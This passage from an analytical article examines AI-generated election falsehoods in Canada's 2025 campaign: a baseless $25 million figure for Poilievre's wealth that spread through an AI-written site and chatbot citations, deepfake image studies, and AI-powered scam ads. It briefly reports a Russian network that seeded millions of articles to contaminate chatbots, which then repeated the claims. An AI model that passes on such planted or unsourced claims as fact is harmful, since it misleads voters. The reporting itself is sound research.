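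Both critics also ask whose falsehoods get checked. De Grosbois wants journalists to scrutinize powerful institutions as well as conspiracy theorists on YouTube, and The Maple argues that government funding for work against disinformation discourages them from doing so. The "worst first" system doesn't fully answer this criticism. It depended heavily on what readers found suspicious and what was spreading on social media, so it was well suited to catching fake cures. Readers might not have reported a misleading ministry statement written in sober language under an official logo.

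## AI-written falsehoods and online scams

On 29 March 2025, a month before Canada's federal election, Radio-Canada published an investigation by Yates into a claim that Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative Party leader, was worth $25 million. Some voters had become convinced it was true. Yates traced the figure to a little-read website whose articles appeared to be AI-generated.

Obvia's *Disinformation, Microtargeting, and AI* (2025), a briefing note from a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, names Yates as the author of the French article, whose headline translates as "How AI-generated disinformation has already infected the federal election". An English version, CBC's *No, Pierre Poilievre's net worth is not $25M* (2025), followed on 1 April. It is presumably a translation or adaptation of his work, since it describes tests and an email by Radio-Canada, but whether CBC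 gave him the byline is unconfirmed.

### From an obscure website to angry voters

In January 2025, someone set up a site called Pierre Poilievre News. Its slogan called it "Your Trusted Source for News on the Conservative Canadian Party". Few people read it, but other AI-generated news sites repeated its figure for Poilievre's fortune, and so did popular chatbots, which cited Pierre Poilievre News as their source.

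By the second half of March, people were citing the number in angry posts. A member of a Facebook group on Canadian politics asked how Poilievre had amassed $25 million on an MP's salary. Someone on X wrote in French that he had that much money despite never having worked outside politics. On Threads, a third person found it suspicious that a career politician was four times richer than the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, who had worked for Goldman Sachs. People were putting Carney's fortune at $6.97 million.

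Canadian politicians typically do not disclose their net worth, and CBC said nobody knows how much Poilievre or Carney is worth.

That gap probably explains how such a small site had so much influence. A chatbot that searches the web for a politician's date of birth will find many pages that agree, but there was no official figure for Poilievre's net worth, so a page with a precise one had little competition. Each copy then made the number look better supported. A voter who doubted a chatbot's answer and searched for a second source could land on another AI-written site with the same figure, with no sign that both had taken it from one page. Obvia describes this as a feedback loop, in which AI systems reuse and redistribute unverified AI-generated information.

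At Métro, Yates could check the photograph of migrants by writing to the man who took it, but in this case there was no equivalent witness. Radio-Canada emailed the person listed in the domain records as the site's creator and received no response, so the published account explains how the figure spread but not where it came from. The software may have invented it, or the site may have copied it from an older page.

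The answer affects whether "disinformation" is the right word in the French headline, since it implies that someone meant to deceive. The site's name and slogan suggest a supporter of Poilievre, yet the figure embarrassed Poilievre and gave his opponents a reason to be angry. An attacker might have posed as a supporter, but it seems at least as likely that someone published many AI-written articles without checking them. In that case, "misinformation" would be the better word, both for what the site published and for what voters repeated.

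### How strong the evidence is

The English headline, with Décrypteurs' usual flat "no", goes further than the article. If nobody knows what Poilievre is worth, nobody outside his circle can rule out $25 million. The reporting shows that the figure has no known basis, which is a good reason not to repeat it. "There is no evidence that Poilievre is worth $25 million" would have been accurate, though a reader skimming headlines might have taken it as a weaker denial than the facts justified. Yates's headline on the Fort McMurray meme had a similar fault.

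The strongest evidence for the chain is the chatbots' citations. When a chatbot gives a figure and links to Pierre Poilievre News, a reporter can see where the answer came from. The $6.97 million figure for Carney also supports it, because two people are unlikely to arrive separately at such a precise number, though they might both guess a round one such as $25 million.

The domain records provide dates and names. The site was created in January, so it could have supplied a claim that spread in March. The records do not show who wrote the articles or whether the same figure had appeared anywhere earlier. CBC was suitably careful, writing that the "culprit appears to be" the site.

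The evidence that AI wrote the articles was that their formatting, syntax and structure were typical of chatbots, and that GPTZero, a detection tool, gave them a 99 per cent chance of being AI-generated. These two tests overlap, because detectors also rely on regularities in the writing, so both could mistake a person's bland, formulaic writing for AI text. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has edited.

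A score of 99 per cent is the tool's own estimate. How much to trust it depends on how often the tool flags human writing and how common AI writing is among the articles being tested. Suppose a detector catches nearly all AI-written articles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. About 98 per cent of its flags will be right if half the articles in a batch are AI-written, but only about half will be right if one in 50 is. A new, unknown site full of articles in a chatbot's style is much closer to the first situation, so Radio-Canada's conclusion was reasonable. It would be risky to use the same score against a single student essay or an established columnist.

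The score also matters less than its prominence suggests, because the figure would be just as baseless if a person had written it. But AI authorship does matter to the larger argument that software was writing articles that other software then presented to voters as fact.

The hardest part to prove is that the claims reached voters through chatbots. None of the people whose posts CBC quoted said where they had found the number. Some may have asked a chatbot, and others may have read one of the copycat sites or believed another post. The article shows that people searching for the leaders' finances often found these claims, but not how many of the angry voters had found them that way.

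### Had AI "infected" the election?

Yates wrote "IA, désinformation et élections : une année de tous les dangers?" (roughly, "AI, disinformation and elections: a year full of dangers?") for J-Source in 2024, when nearly half the world's population was due to vote and there was considerable worry about AI and elections. The question in the introduction is whether disinformation amplified by AI could influence results, but it is unclear how Yates himself answered it. His views on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that show people doing or saying what they did not) are also unclear, because the Poilievre case was about text.

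Obvia cites a July 2024 survey in which more than 70% of Canadian respondents were very concerned about online disinformation because of its potential influence on political debate. In January 2025, Décrypteurs devoted an episode to Romania, which had annulled a presidential election after a Russian influence campaign on TikTok, and to the possible risks for Canada.

Assessments published after the Canadian election of 28 April were calmer. On 6 May, Radio-Canada published a report by Yates's colleague Nicholas De Rosa under a headline that called the impact of generative AI limited. Obvia cites that report for the finding that AI-generated content seems to have misled few voters. *L'écosystème canadien de l'information durant l'élection fédérale de 2025*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's report on its monitoring of the campaign, concluded that nothing had compromised the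 integrity or outcome of the election. It found no evidence of material covert foreign interference, though it judged that the United States and China had both affected the political environment. It also described an information system under growing stress, in which influencers were louder than parties, politicians or the traditional media.

De Rosa's headline and Yates's are compatible if "infected" means only that AI-written falsehoods had entered the campaign, which Yates showed on at least one subject. But the word suggests that falsehoods spread throughout the campaign and damaged it, and a false figure for one leader's wealth is poor evidence of that. The metaphor suits the chatbots better. In the same month, the American company NewsGuard used it in a report on "the infection of Western AI chatbots" by a Russian propaganda network. According to Obvia's summary, the network published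 3.6 million false articles in 2024 on rarely visited sites to contaminate AI models. The ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time in NewsGuard's tests. Pierre Poilievre News had a similar effect on a tiny scale, perhaps without anyone intending it.

#### What the image study measured

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed figures on AI content in the election. The researchers collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April and ran the images through a detector they had trained. It flagged about 11,000 of them, or 5.86%. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

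The study used "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, a broader meaning than usual. Just under half of the flagged images were either harmless political material, such as memes and satire, or not political at all. Many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays. Flagged images received 0.5% of all views in the X sample, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most generally had modest followings.

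Livernoche and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,220 images from the same collection that they had checked by hand. It correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. If those rates held throughout, the true share of fakes would be about 6.6%, which supports their conclusion that their total is probably a slight underestimate. But about one flagged image in eight would be real, and more than one in three on Bluesky, where fakes were rarer. These estimates are rough because the error rate for real images rests on only eight or nine mistakes.

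The study's political comparison also needs care, because much of the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning accounts reflects where people post. Overall, the detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% from left-leaning ones, but most of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where AI images were scarce in general. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. On Bluesky, the left-leaning rate was slightly higher than the right-leaning one. The political labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them after reading only five recent posts per author and often answered "unknown".

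Realistic fabricated images that could pass for news photographs were uncommon but got more views than most other political categories, which gives some support to worries about deepfakes. CTV News reported during the campaign that fake pictures of Carney or Poilievre could be hard to recognise. A few images could therefore have fooled many people despite a low average, although the study did not measure whether anyone believed what they saw.

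#### Why it does not settle the chatbot question

None of this tests Yates's finding. The study would have missed all three of the voters' posts that CBC quoted. Two were on Facebook and Threads, which it did not cover, and the third was posted on X at least three weeks before data collection began. The claim was also a sentence containing a number, so people could repeat it without an image.

Chatbot answers are even harder to count, because outsiders can't see them unless the person who received them posts them. During the pandemic, Yates had complained that platforms reveal little about how many people a post reaches, but posts at least have a public share count. The $25 million claim came to light only because people were angry enough to write about it. Others may have asked the same question, believed the answer and said nothing.

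Researchers can gather partial evidence by questioning chatbots and recording the answers. Obvia cites a 2024 test in which about half of 130 chatbot responses to questions about elections were inaccurate. In a 2026 audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy questioned four leading AI models about 2,267 Canadian news stories, in English and French, with web search turned off. For stories from the period covered by the models' training, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those responses named no source.

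That result is relevant to Yates's work because he traced the $25 million through the chatbots' citations of the site. Without a citation, a reporter would have had to search for the earliest copy of the number and guess which page the software had used. Voters would have had even fewer clues. However, the 92% applies to models answering from memory. The chatbots in Yates's story cited web sources, and the audit tested such answers separately, on 140 articles.

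To find out how much chatbots affected the election, researchers would need to know how many voters asked them about the candidates, what answers they gave and whether voters believed those answers. The companies that run the chatbots have at least some of the data on the questions and answers, but outsiders can't yet study it. There is good evidence that AI images had little reach on the platforms examined, but much weaker evidence on whether chatbots affected the election.

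Researchers who look only at still images also miss AI-generated video. In *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025), DFRLab, an American research group that investigates online manipulation, describes YouTube channels that used AI to imitate Canadian news programmes. The channels promoted stories about election fraud, political corruption and Alberta separatism, and they reached millions before YouTube removed most of them. But DFRLab found many of the channels active in June, after the vote, so their total audience does not measure their influence on the campaign.

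### Fake news as investment advertising

Scammers used the same tools, and the same public interest in the election, to steal money. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, describes Facebook advertisements that imitated CBC, CTV and the Toronto Sun. Some showed false articles, and others showed deepfake videos styled as news reports. The advertisements used political stories to attract readers' attention and the outlets' names to appear believable, all to promote fraudulent investments.

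Since 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, has blocked news on its platforms in Canada in a dispute over a federal law. Facebook users could not share real news stories, but scammers could still buy ads that impersonated news outlets. The block made the fakes harder to spot, because a user who saw a false CBC story in an ad could not compare it with real CBC stories in the same feed.

Lavigne and colleagues had identified more than 40 pages running such advertisements since the start of the campaign. A week later, a follow-up from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, reported 83. Some of that increase may reflect better searching, since the figures count the pages researchers had found. They don't show how many people lost money, or how much.

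Tracing the people responsible was difficult. Nearly 40% of the advertisers gave no location, and none said they were in Canada. The rest most often named the United States, Ukraine or Vietnam, but scammers have good reason to lie about their location. The pages resembled a worldwide network of an estimated 3.8 million Facebook pages that another organisation, Reset Tech, had documented, but their names were not enough to prove a link.

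Yates did none of this research, and he has no confirmed investigation of an online scam to his name. The method he used in the Poilievre case would only partly help a reporter investigate one. Domain records can show when a fake news site appeared and sometimes who registered it, but a professional fraudster is more likely than an amateur publisher to give false details. The reporter would also need to trace the payments, which usually requires help from victims, banks or the police.
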